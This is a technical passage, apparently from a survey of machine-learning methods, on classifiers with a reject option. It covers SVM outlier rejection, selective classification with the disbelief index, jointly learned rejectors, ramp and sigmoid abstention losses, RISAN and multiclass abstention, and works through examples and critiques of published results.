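| λ | b | Labelled +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | every x above 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.011 | from about 0 to 4.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.114 | from about 0 to 3.19 |
| 1 | −0.568 | from about 0 to 2.46 |

With λ = 0, the ordinary SVM still returns +1 at x = 6, where the score is about 0.000004. Even a small λ closes the region, and because the Gaussian falls steeply, a tenfold change in λ moves the outer edge by less than 1. The boundary near zero hardly moves, so in this example the outlier protection has little effect on the separation between the known classes. The width of the kernel matters more. With a kernel ten times as wide, the outer edge for λ = 0.02 moves from about 4 to about 39, although the region is still bounded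 in the sense of the theorem.

In practice, λ has to be below C times the number of positive examples. Mendes Júnior and colleagues choose it by a search on validation data that discards every setting with a non-negative b. They have no proof that the chosen λ will also give a negative b on the full training set. If it doesn't, the user has to increase λ and train again, though this was never necessary in their experiments.

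Mendes Júnior and colleagues tested the method on about twenty data sets, training on 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes and including the rest only in the test. The Specialized SVM ranked first on most of their measures of accuracy, but two methods based on extreme value statistics were close behind. Their results also suggest why SVMs with Gaussian kernels often detect objects well without any such term. Most of the ordinary one-versus-all SVMs already had a negative b, whereas only about half did when each SVM compared just two classes. Their informal explanation is that in the one-versus-all design the many negative examples tend to surround the positive ones. In their illustration with three classes, the class that formed a ring around the other two had no negative examples outside it, and its positive region was unbounded.

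### What outlier rejection costs between known classes

Tightening the region a classifier accepts eventually excludes inputs that it would have labelled correctly. *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers* (Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues, 2006) studies this trade-off for a classifier that has to find a target class and has examples of some other classes, though new ones may appear later. The classifier accepts an input as the target class only if the input passes two thresholds, one on the comparison with the known non-targets and one on the density of the target class.

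The running example can stand in for theirs, which also used two normal distributions and a uniform unseen class. Let +1 be the target class, and let the unseen inputs be spread evenly from −10 to 10. The comparison with class −1 requires x to be above 0, and the density threshold requires x to be close enough to 1:

| Accepted as target | Targets accepted | Known non-targets accepted | Unseen inputs accepted |
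|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 0 to 4 | 84.0% | 15.9% | 20% |
| 0 to 2.96 | 81.6% | 15.9% | 15% |
| 0 to 2 | 68.3% | 15.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 38.3% | 6.1% | 5% |

A loose density threshold removes more than half of the accepted outliers and almost no targets. Tightening it loses targets quickly and removes few additional outliers. Landgrebe and colleagues found the same pattern. They recommend first setting the threshold between the known classes, because data are available for it, and then choosing a density threshold that encloses the target class without losing too many targets.

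To compare models, they extended the ROC curve with a third axis for the share of unseen inputs accepted, and used the volume under the resulting surface as a score. The unseen inputs are artificial and uniform, so this third axis in effect measures the size of the accepted region. In a simulation with two features, the ranking of the models depended on the reject option:

| Model | Error without density threshold | Error with density threshold |
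|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary | 35.3% | 19.7% |
| Quadratic boundary | 42.0% | 11.6% |
| Mixture of three normal distributions per class | 40.4% | 8.7% |

These figures average the error rates on targets, known non-targets and unseen inputs. The linear model was the best of the three without a density threshold and the worst with one. The mixture model did badly without a threshold because it drew a boundary around the known non-targets and accepted everything outside it, a flaw that error rates on the known classes alone would not have shown.

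They also tested the thresholds on real classes kept out of training. On a task of distinguishing nasal from oral speech sounds, a density threshold reduced the error of a quadratic model by 22 percentage points. The same model gained nothing from the threshold when the five features were compressed to three. On satellite images, a model that assigns each input to the nearest class mean did slightly worse with the threshold. The volume score mostly identified the unsuitable models, but it rated one linear model for the satellite images well above another (0.612 against 0.489), although the second gained slightly more from the threshold. The test sets contained only targets and unseen classes, so these gains do not include any effect on known non-targets.

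Landgrebe's 2007 thesis, *Operating Characteristics for the Design and Optimisation of Classification Systems*, which reprints the article, also contains an earlier design that runs a one-class model first and passes the inputs it accepts to an ordinary classifier, so each stage can use the model that suits it. The two-stage design did better than a density threshold on some real data sets, but not on all.

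Landgrebe and colleagues pointed out that no threshold for outliers is optimal in the usual sense, because nobody knows the distribution of a class that has not appeared yet. Franc and colleagues (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for the case where that distribution is known. They defined the problem in three ways, one with costs and two with limits on error rates, and showed that the best rule in all three combines a score for how likely the input is to be an outlier with a score for how likely the predicted label is to be wrong.

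To include costs, let r be the probability that an input is an outlier, and let m be the probability that the best label is wrong if the input is not an outlier. If any label on an outlier is an error, labelling the input has an expected cost of r + (1 − r)m, and the classifier should abstain when this is above d. At d = 0.25, an input with m = 0 should get a label if r is below 0.25, but with m = 0.15, r must be below about 0.12. Separate thresholds for ambiguity and unfamiliarity would let the classifier label some inputs it should reject. For example, an input with r = 0.2 and m = 0.2 passes a limit of 0.25 on each, but labelling it has an expected cost of 0.36.

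## A separate function that decides when to abstain

Most of the SVMs in the earlier sections abstain when the score is close to zero. This works only if the ambiguous inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, but they may lie elsewhere. For example, a blood test might separate sick patients from healthy ones except in one range of high values that a common drug also produces.

Suppose inputs x are spread evenly between −5 and 5. The label is the sign of x, except between 3 and 4, where it is positive or negative with equal probability. The score is f(x) = x and the rejection cost d is 0.2.

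| Where the classifier abstains | Rejected | Errors, share of all inputs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| within 1 of zero | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| within 4 of zero | 80% | 0% | 0.16 |
| from 0 to 4 | 40% | 0% | 0.08 |
| above 3 | 20% | 0% | 0.04 |
| from 3 to 4 | 10% | 0% | 0.02 |

A band around zero would have to cover everything from −3 to 3 to reach the first doubtful input, so the best band is empty and the cost stays at 0.05. Tortorella's two thresholds do no better, because they would have to reject everything from 0 to 4. A separate rejector is a function r(x) that makes the classifier abstain when r(x) is zero or negative. The line r(x) = 3 − x lowers the cost to 0.04, and the parabola r(x) = (x − 3)(x − 4) lowers it to 0.02.

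Chow's rule gives the same region as the parabola, since η is 1/2 between 3 and 4 and is 0 or 1 everywhere else. A band would therefore work on a score that followed η, but a straight line cannot follow it. A double hinge SVM with a flexible kernel could, but its boundary between the classes would also be flexible, which takes more data to learn. In 2016, *Learning with Rejection*, by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, used a similar example to argue that training should produce two functions, one for the label and one for abstaining. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener had separated the two decisions a few years earlier because they wanted to know how far a limited training set justifies each label.

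### Abstaining where good classifiers disagree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns labels, and the selection function g equals 1 where the pair returns the label and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, and risk is the error rate on the inputs that receive a label. Plotting coverage against risk gives the risk-coverage curve, their version of Chow's error-reject curve.

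El-Yaniv and Wiener began with problems in which some classifier in the chosen class labels every input correctly. Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a line, and the training set has negative examples at −3 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 2. Every threshold between −1 and 1 fits these data. Their rule abstains between −1 and 1, where the fitting classifiers disagree, and labels all other inputs. The true classifier is one of those that fit, so every label the rule returns is certain to be right. No other rule with this guarantee can label more inputs, because where two fitting classifiers disagree, either could be the true one.

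This certainty lowers coverage. With N classifiers in the class and n training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound implies that, with probability at least 95%, the rule rejects at most a share (0.69N + 3)/n of inputs. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, that is about 7%. Infinite classes have no such general bound. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's constructions, the inputs lie on two arcs that face each other, and a straight line between the arcs determines the labels. The lines that fit the training examples agree only inside polygons, which touch the arcs only at their corners. The rule therefore rejects practically every new input, however many examples it has. If the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, though, the rule's rejection rate for linear classifiers shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

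### The guarantee with noisy labels

When labels are noisy, usually no classifier fits the training data perfectly. In 2011 El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, replaced the classifiers that fit perfectly with those that fit nearly as well as the best one:

1. Find the classifier with the fewest training errors, f̂.
2. Collect every classifier whose training error rate is within a tolerance of f̂'s.
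3. Return f̂'s label if all the collected classifiers agree on the input, and abstain otherwise.

The tolerance is

4 √( 2 (V ln(2en/V) + ln(8/p)) / n ),

where p is the allowed probability of failure. V is the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on D features have V = D + 1.

Let f* be the classifier in the class with the lowest true error rate. With probability at least 1 − p, the selective classifier gives the same label as f* on every input it labels. The proof uses a standard bound on the gap between training and true error rates that holds for all classifiers in the class at once. This bound limits how many more training errors f* can make than f̂, so f* is among the collected classifiers. Therefore, f̂ agrees with f* wherever all the collected classifiers agree.

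El-Yaniv and Wiener also bounded the rejection rate by Bθ(2 × tolerance)^β. The constants B and β describe the noise. A classifier whose error rate is ε above that of f* can differ from f* on at most a share Bε^β of inputs, where β is at most 1. The constant θ is the disagreement coefficient. If every classifier in a set differs from f* on at most a share s of inputs, the inputs on which they do not all agree make up at most a share θs. For thresholds on a line, θ is 2 because a threshold can move in either direction. At best, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/2), up to logarithms.

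The constants in the tolerance are too large for small data sets. With eight features, 100 training examples and p = 0.05, the tolerance is 3.7. No error rate exceeds 1, so the rule collects every classifier and always abstains. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 requires about 370,000 examples.

A more basic limitation, as with Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's method, is that the guarantee compares the classifier with f*, not with Chow's rule. In the coin-flip example with thresholds on the line, f* switches labels at 0. With enough data, all the near-best thresholds are close to 0, so they agree on every input between 3 and 4. The method then labels those inputs, and its cost approaches 0.05, the same as for the empty band. It abstains because of doubt about which classifier is best, and more data removes that doubt. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025)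 makes a related objection, that the selection function need not come close to the lowest possible error rate on the labelled inputs.

The method also suits active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) points out that such a program can request labels for the inputs on which the selective classifier abstains.

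### Retraining with the opposite label

The near-best classifiers can't all be listed when there are infinitely many, but El-Yaniv and Wiener found that one extra training run per input is enough to decide whether to abstain. For an input x, the run finds the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that disagree with f̂ on x. If its training error rate is within the tolerance, two near-best classifiers disagree on x, so the rule abstains. Otherwise, every classifier that disagrees with f̂ on x is outside the tolerance, and the rule returns f̂'s label.

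They call the rise in the training error rate the disbelief index. A large rise means that the data are strong evidence against the opposite label. Rejecting inputs in order from the lowest index to the highest gives a whole risk-coverage curve, so the impractically large tolerance is no longer needed.

The six training examples used for data replication (negative at −4, −3 and 1, positive at −1, 3 and 4) show how the index works. A classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at some threshold misclassifies at least one of them.

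| New input | Fewest errors | Fewest errors with the opposite label | Disbelief index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 |

Every input between −3 and 3 has an index of 0, since a threshold at −2 and one at 2 make one error each. Such ties are common in small training sets.

Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is itself intractable in general, so El-Yaniv and Wiener approximate it with SVMs:

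1. Draw 11 bootstrap samples, each made by picking examples from the training set at random with replacement.
2. On each sample, train an SVM with C = 100,000, so that training errors matter far more than the margin.
3. Add the new input with the opposite label and ten times the weight of all the training examples together, train again, and record the rise in training errors.
4. Take the median of the 11 rises as the index, and break ties by distance from the boundary.

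With one feature, this ranking often resembles the ranking by distance, but with more features the two can differ greatly. Suppose the positive examples have a first feature of 1, the negative ones have −1, and the second feature ranges from −1 to 1 in both classes. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) are equally far from the boundary. Any straight boundary that labels (1, 0) negative mislabels at least half of the positive examples, but a slight tilt of the boundary is enough to label (1, 100) negative without causing any training errors. The disbelief index therefore treats (1, 100) as doubtful, which gives the method some protection against outliers.

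### How the disbelief index compared with distance

El-Yaniv and Wiener compared the two rankings on six medical data sets, including the Pima diabetes data and the liver data with the doubtful labels. They drew 100 training and 200 test examples at random (29 test for hepatitis, the smallest set), used linear SVMs and repeated the test 500 times. The index gave significantly lower error rates on five data sets and about the same on hepatitis. On the Pima data, ranking by distance never brought the error rate on the patients it classified below 8%, even when it rejected almost everyone. With the index, the error rate fell steadily to zero as the rejection rate rose.

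The journal version, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015), adds Gaussian kernels, with which the index did significantly better than the distance method on all six data sets. The paper also reports how much coverage the distance method needs to match the index's error rate. On the Haberman data, which record survival after breast cancer surgery, the distance method could not match that error rate at any coverage once the index labelled fewer than 80% of patients.

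Part of the gain may come from using 11 bootstrap samples, because the distance method used only one SVM. Averaging the distances from 11 SVMs would have made the comparison fairer. The 500 repetitions reuse the same few hundred patients, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about performance on new patients.

The journal paper includes an artificial example with known noise. The inputs lie in a rectangle crossed by a sine curve. An input above the curve is positive with probability 0.95, and one below it with probability 0.05. With 50 training examples and a polynomial kernel of degree 5, the low values of the index followed the curve far better than the distances did. However, the error rates of the two methods were statistically indistinguishable until they rejected more than 40% of inputs. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would never abstain here, because every input has a label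 with probability 0.95. Abstaining helps only because 50 examples cannot determine exactly where the curve runs.

The main practical drawback is computing time, because each new input requires training 11 extra SVMs. That is manageable with 100 training examples and 200 test inputs, but a day-long heart recording with 100,000 beats would take 1.1 million training runs. Wiener and El-Yaniv suggest computing the decision to label or abstain on a large set of unlabelled inputs, then training an ordinary classifier to predict that decision. This classifier would serve as a separate rejector, and the slow step would happen only once.

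### Learning the classifier and the rejector together

Cortes and colleagues train the score f and the rejector r together. For an example with label y, the cost is

- 1 if r(x) is positive and the sign of f(x) is wrong
- d if r(x) is zero or negative
- 0 otherwise

The band is the special case r(x) = |f(x)| − δ. This cost is a step function and therefore as hard to minimise as Fumera and Roli's, so Cortes and colleagues built two convex losses that are never below it. An error counts only if y f and −r are both at most zero, and in that case their average is at most zero as well. Replacing the pair of conditions with the average, and the steps with hinges, gives the max-hinge loss

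max( 1 + (α/2)(r − y f), d(1 − βr), 0 ).

The plus-hinge loss adds the two hinges instead of taking the larger:

max( 1 + (α/2)(r − y f), 0 ) + max( d(1 − βr), 0 ).

They proved that, with α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − 2d), the functions f and r that minimise the expected max-hinge loss make the same decisions as Chow's rule. At d = 0.2, β is 5/3, and the minimum is always at one of these points:

| Decision | y f | r | Real cost | Max-hinge loss |
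|---|---|---|---|---|
| right label | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong label | −2.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| abstain | 0 | −0.96 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Here the loss is exactly 2.6 times the real cost, so the decision with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest expected loss. With the same constants and d = 0.2, the minimiser of the plus-hinge loss abstains only if the less likely label has a probability above 1/3, instead of the correct threshold of 0.2. Setting α = β = 1 corrects this.

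A second theorem bounds the excess cost by the excess max-hinge loss divided by (1 − d)(1 − 2d). At d = 0.2, if the loss is 10% above its minimum, the cost is at most 54% above that of Chow's rule, compared with 20% under Bartlett and Wegkamp's theorem. At d = 0.45, the same 10% excess loss allows a cost almost five times that of Chow's rule, so the new bound is of little use when the rejection cost is high.

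As in Bartlett and Wegkamp's theorem, the minimum is over all possible functions, but a separate rejector is most useful when f comes from a limited family. For limited families, Cortes and colleagues proved consistency only for problems in which some pair labels every input correctly without abstaining, which excludes the coin-flip example. The loss also depends on the sizes of f and r as well as their signs. The pair with the lowest cost in the example, f(x) = x and r(x) = (x − 3)(x − 4), accepts x = −5 and labels it correctly, but its max-hinge loss there is 34.5 because r is 72 and y f is only 5. Training may therefore choose a different pair, and no theorem shows that this pair would reach a cost of 0.02.

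### The quadratic program

Each function gets its own kernel. Let f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b and r(x) = u·Φ′(x) + b′, where Φ and Φ′ are the spaces into which the two kernels map the inputs. Training solves

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (λ′/2)‖u‖² + Σ ξᵢ

subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 + (α/2)(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ f(xᵢ))
- ξᵢ ≥ d(1 − βr(xᵢ))
- ξᵢ ≥ 0

This is a convex quadratic program, like an ordinary SVM, and standard solvers can handle it. Hendrickx and colleagues mention that integrated rejectors may need a new training algorithm, a drawback this method avoids. With a linear kernel for f and a polynomial kernel of degree 2 for r, the rejection region can be an ellipsoid. It can also be the usual band, since |f(x)| ≤ δ is equivalent to f(x)² ≤ δ².

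A flexible rejector can overfit. Suppose that 10% of all labels are wrong at random. A classifier that never abstains has a cost of 0.10. On the training set, a very flexible rejector can reject only the mislabelled examples and lower the cost to 0.02. But new inputs near those examples are no more likely than others to have a wrong label, so each rejection there costs 0.2 and saves only 0.1 on average. In Cortes and colleagues' learning bound, the gap between the training cost and the true cost grows with the richness of the classifier family plus (1 + d) times the richness of the rejector family. The constant λ′ limits the rejector, and the user has to tune it separately from λ.

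### Experiments against the double hinge SVM

Cortes and colleagues compared the max-hinge version with the double hinge SVM on seven public data sets. They split each at random into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1, five times. For both methods they tried polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 3 and Gaussian kernels of three widths, and chose the settings with the lowest validation cost. At d = 0.25 the test results were:

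| Data | Cost, double hinge | Cost, joint | Rejected, double hinge | Rejected, joint | Errors, double hinge | Errors, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5% | 70.0% | 22.7% | 4.3% |
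| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% | 13.6% | 0.3% |

They describe the errors as those on non-rejected points, but the costs add up only if the errors are shares of all inputs. Joint training had a lower cost on six data sets, and the difference was significant at the 1% level on five of them. In plots for other values of d, joint training also had a lower cost at most values.

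The Pima result contains a mistake. Rejecting 70% of patients at a loss of 0.25 each gives an average loss of at least 0.175, but the reported average is 0.171. If the rejection and error rates are right, the average loss is 0.218 and the improvement over the double hinge SVM shrinks from 0.070 to 0.023.

On the cod and skin data, better choices about what to reject cannot explain the whole gain over the double hinge SVM, because the joint method's classifier was also more accurate. On the cod data, the joint method rejected 2.4% of the inputs and mislabelled 9.2%, so it would have mislabelled at most 11.6% without abstaining. The double hinge SVM mislabelled 13.0% even after rejecting 18.6%. On the skin data, the joint method would have mislabelled at most 8.2% without abstaining, while the double hinge SVM mislabelled 13.5% even with abstention.

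Unequal tuning may be one reason. For the joint method, Cortes and colleagues tried 11 values each of λ and λ′ with six kernels, which gives 726 settings even if f and r share a kernel. For the double hinge SVM, they list 12 thresholds, which gives 72 settings with the six kernels. They list no search over the limit on its weights, a setting that strongly affects any SVM.

On three of the data sets, abstaining on every input would have been a strong baseline, with a loss of 0.25. The double hinge SVM did worse than that on the Haberman data and barely better on the Pima data. On the liver data, the joint method rejected 98% of the inputs and gained almost nothing over abstaining on all of them.

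Cortes and colleagues also tried to compare the rejection regions alone, by changing the double hinge SVM's threshold until it rejected as many inputs as the joint method and then comparing the errors. This is the right test, but at least one figure is wrong. They report that the double hinge SVM's error rate on the australian data rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when it rejected 17.2% of inputs instead of 13.6%. Widening the rejection band can only remove errors, so the rate could not have gone above about 10%, even as a share of the inputs the SVM labelled.

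The best evidence for the central idea is therefore qualitative. In Cortes and colleagues' plot of the skin data, the double hinge SVM abstains only along the boundary between the classes, while the joint method also abstains in other areas. Their table doesn't include an ordinary SVM with a tuned threshold, but they did try the plain hinge loss and reported that the double hinge loss did better. Grandvalet and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two losses.

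### Costs and extensions

Like the double hinge SVM, the joint method needs retraining for each value of d. El-Yaniv and Wiener's index does not depend on d, so a user can change the cut-off at any time, but must train new SVMs for every input. Once trained, the joint method computes only two sums over training examples for each input. It suits problems in which the doubtful inputs lie in a definite region and there is enough data to find it. With 100 examples, the coin-flip interval would contain about ten, five of them apparently mislabelled, which is little data for fitting a second function.

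The same three researchers later applied joint learning to boosting, which adds up many simple rules. In *Boosting with Abstention*, each step adds a pair of simple functions, one for the label and one for abstaining. With the exponential loss, training minimises the average of

exp(r − y f) + d exp(−br), with b = 2√((1 − d)/d),

plus a penalty on the weights of the rules. At d = 0.2, b is 4. They proved that no other value of b reproduces Chow's decisions, and reported significantly better results than those of two methods that threshold a score, including the double hinge SVM. This version avoids choosing two kernels, since its rules are simple cut-offs on single features, but d again has to be known before training. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) extends the joint approach to more than two classes.

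Kernels are the main obstacle to using these methods on large data sets. A kernel method compares every pair of training examples, which means ten billion kernel values for 100,000 examples, and using a different kernel for the rejector doubles that number. *RISAN* (Kalra, Shah and Manwani, 2021) gives this poor scaling as one reason to replace kernels with neural networks. It also criticizes existing kernel methods for using the same band width for every input, which is true of the double hinge SVM but not of the earlier method of Cortes and colleagues, where r varies with x.

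## Abstention losses and learned rejectors in deep networks

Kalra and colleagues proposed RISAN, a neural network, in place of kernel methods. Like a double hinge SVM, RISAN abstains when its score f(x) is close enough to zero, but the width of the band around zero can change from input to input. Its training loss comes from an earlier loss for kernel classifiers.

### From ramps to smooth steps

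*Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* replaces the double hinge loss, which keeps rising inside the rejection region, with a staircase whose steps have sloping sides. Write z = y f(x), and let the classifier abstain when |f(x)| is at most ρ. The loss is

(d/μ)([μ + ρ − z]₊ − [ρ − μ² − z]₊) + ((1 − d)/μ)([μ − ρ − z]₊ − [−ρ − μ² − z]₊),

where [a]₊ means max(0, a) and μ, between 0 and 1, sets the steepness of the slopes. For a wide enough band, the loss is 0 for a clearly correct label, (1 + μ)d in the middle of the band and 1 + μ for a clearly wrong label. As μ shrinks, it approaches the real cost. Training chooses f and ρ together, so the user has no threshold to set afterwards.

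The staircase-shaped loss is not convex, but each of its ramps is the difference between two convex functions. The training algorithm replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. Each round lowers the loss, although the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. The solution is sparse because only examples near the two edges of the rejection band have nonzero weights, whereas in the SVM of Grandvalet and colleagues every rejected example has a nonzero weight.

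The tests compared this classifier with the double hinge SVM on two artificial data sets, 351 radar signals (Ionosphere) and 195 voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease:

| Data | Cost at d = 0.2, ramp | Cost at d = 0.2, hinge | Rejected at d = 0.2, ramp | Rejected at d = 0.2, hinge | Cost at d = 0.5, ramp | Cost at d = 0.5, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 0.155 | 0.170 | 43% | 73% | 0.136 | 0.297 |
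| Artificial 2 | 0.182 | 0.162 | 51% | 40% | 0.178 | 0.184 |
| Ionosphere | 0.044 | 0.040 | 3% | 17% | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Parkinson's | 0.095 | 0.125 | 38% | 30% | 0.133 | 0.139 |

The largest difference is in the last two columns, where neither method abstains. At d = 0.5 the double hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss, so the gap between 0.136 and 0.297 comes entirely from a better boundary. The researchers randomly flipped 10% of the labels in that data set. A mislabelled example far from the boundary has a very large hinge loss, but its double ramp loss is at most 1 + μ.

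On the same data set, the rejection region was also wrong. With 10% of labels flipped everywhere, the more likely label for every input has probability 0.9, so Chow's rule never abstains at d = 0.2. The double ramp classifier rejected 43% of inputs and had a higher loss than when it labelled them all.

Kulin Shah and Naresh Manwani rounded off the staircase in *Online Active Learning of Reject Option Classifiers* (2019). Their double sigmoid loss is

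2d σ(z − ρ) + 2(1 − d) σ(z + ρ), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(γa)).

This smooth loss has the same two steps as the double ramp with μ = 1, at ρ and −ρ, and the steps have the same heights. With d = 0.2, γ = 1 and ρ = 3, the loss is 0.02 at z = 6, 0.46 at z = 0 and 1.92 at z = −6. These values are close to twice the true losses, which are 0 for a correct prediction, 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error. A smooth loss suits neural networks because they are trained with gradients.

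Kalra and colleagues give a proof that the score minimising this loss makes the same decisions as Chow's rule, but this holds only if the band is wide compared with the range over which the sigmoids rise. With d = 0.2, γ = 1 and ρ fixed at 1, the classifier with the best score abstains only where η is between 0.38 and 0.62, instead of between 0.2 and 0.8. With ρ = 3 the limits are 0.206 and 0.794. If the network can choose ρ separately for each input, it can make the band as wide as needed, and the lowest possible expected loss is exactly twice the risk of Chow's rule.

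### How RISAN varies the band

A neural network uses layers of simple units to turn an input into a list of features, and its output units combine these features into scores. RISAN has two such outputs, f(x) and ρ(x), and abstains when |f(x)| ≤ ρ(x). In the earlier example, where the label is the sign of x except for coin flips between 3 and 4, f(x) = x would be enough to predict the label, and ρ(x) would only have to rise above 4 for x between 3 and 4. The classifier would then reject exactly the doubtful tenth of the inputs, which no constant ρ could do with this f.

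Another version has a third, auxiliary output that learns the labels by cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class). This output is meant to help the shared layers learn useful features and is discarded after training.

Kalra and colleagues compared RISAN with the double hinge SVM and with a sparse SVM trained on the double ramp loss, using two small data sets. RISAN had a lower loss on the Ionosphere data and about the same loss on records of liver patients. On larger data sets, they compared it with two other abstaining networks, SelectiveNet and the Deep Abstaining Classifier. The tasks included distinguishing cats from dogs, cars from trucks, handwritten 1s from 7s, and mammograms with abnormalities from those without. RISAN was slightly better than SelectiveNet. Its auxiliary output improved accuracy by one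 to two percentage points, and this gain comes from the classifier because the auxiliary output plays no part in deciding what to reject.

The clearest advantage appeared when they flipped labels in the training data:

| Share of labels flipped | RISAN's lead in accuracy at low rejection rates, cats and dogs | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | at least 6–7 points | at least 6–7 points |
| 40% | about 10 points | about 5 points |

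These leads occur at low rejection rates, where the networks label nearly everything, so the leads again reflect a better classifier. The double sigmoid loss for a wrong label is at most 2, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded, which pushes the network to fit mislabelled examples. An ordinary network trained on a bounded loss might therefore do equally well.

Label noise also changes the meaning of d. If 20% of labels are flipped, the probability that a training label is +1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for every input. A network that learned these probabilities exactly would reject every input at any d below 0.2, even clear pictures of cats. With 40% flipped, it would reject every input at any d below 0.4.

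Kalra and colleagues argue for specifying a rejection cost d instead of a target coverage, since SelectiveNet rejects its quota even when the classes are easy to separate. This is reasonable for users who know d, but a clinic that can review 10% of its cases has a quota anyway. They do not compare against an ordinary network with a threshold on its output, so their results do not show whether training a rejector is worth the trouble.

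### More than two classes

RISAN handles only two classes. With more, the sign of a single score can't give the label, so the convex losses of the earlier sections need a new form. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives three such losses for kernel classifiers, starting with an abstention cost of d = 1/2, where Chow's rule returns a label only if one class has a probability of at least 1/2.

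One of the three is the one-versus-all design. The classifier returns the class with the highest score if that score is above a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Without a reject option, this method is not consistent for three or more classes, because when no class has a probability above 1/2, the ideal score is negative for every class and comparing the scores is unreliable. With abstention at d = 1/2, the method is consistent because the classifier should reject exactly these inputs.

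Their own design needs fewer score functions. It gives each class a code of plus and minus signs and learns one function per position, so four classes need two functions, u₁ and u₂, and 1,024 classes need ten. With the codes (+, +), (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −), the loss for an example of the first class is

max(0, 1 + max(−u₁, −u₂)).

The classifier returns that class when both functions are above 1/2 and abstains when either is between −1/2 and 1/2. At an input where class k has probability p, scores that match its code have an expected loss of 2(1 − p), while scores of zero have an expected loss of 1. Abstaining is therefore better when p is below 1/2 for every class. For smaller d, they change the slopes as Bartlett and Wegkamp did, which gives Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss when there are two classes. The method does not cover d above 1/2, where abstaining can still be worthwhile if there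 are many classes.

They then tested the classifiers on six public data sets, with Gaussian kernels and thresholds chosen to give fixed rejection rates. The third classifier used the Crammer–Singer loss, a standard multiclass version of the hinge loss. The error percentages were:

| Data | Classes | One-versus-all, 0% / 20% rejected | Sign codes, 0% / 20% rejected | Crammer–Singer, 0% / 20% rejected |
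|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 6 | 8.3 / 2.5 | 8.15 / 2.4 | 10.25 / 5.6 |
| Yeast | 10 | 38.8 / 26 | 42.7 / 29.7 | 44.4 / 34.5 |
| Letters | 26 | 2.8 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.6 | 4.8 / 1.4 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 17.1 / 8.2 | 20.5 / 13 | 31.5 / 24.6 |
| Image regions | 7 | 5.1 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 1.6 | 5.8 / 2.2 |
| Forest cover | 7 | 28.1 / 19.3 | 29.4 / 20.4 | 32.2 / 23.6 |

On every data set, the most accurate method without rejection was also best or tied for best at 20% rejection. The sign codes mainly save time. On the forest data, they took just under two hours for training and prediction, compared with 6.6 hours for one-versus-all and 13.3 for Crammer–Singer.

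### Abstention as an extra class

For neural networks, a simpler idea is to add "abstain" to the list of classes. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a loss for this in 2020, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derived it from the real cost. If abstaining counts as failing to return the correct label, the real cost of a decision is

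[decision is not the correct label] + (1 − d) × [decision is not "abstain"] − (1 − d),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A correct label gives 0 + (1 − d) − (1 − d) = 0, a wrong one gives 1, and abstaining gives 1 − (1 − d) = d. The last term is a constant. The network can therefore train on each example twice, once with its true label and once with the label "abstain" and weight 1 − d. Sousa and Cardoso's SVM also trained on two copies of every example, although they used the copies to obtain two boundaries.

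With cross-entropy as the loss, the network's ideal outputs for the classes and "abstain" are proportional to the true class probabilities and 1 − d. For example, if d = 0.2 and an input has class probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, each divided by 1.8, so "abstain" has the highest output. This happens whenever no class has a probability above 0.8, which is Chow's rule.

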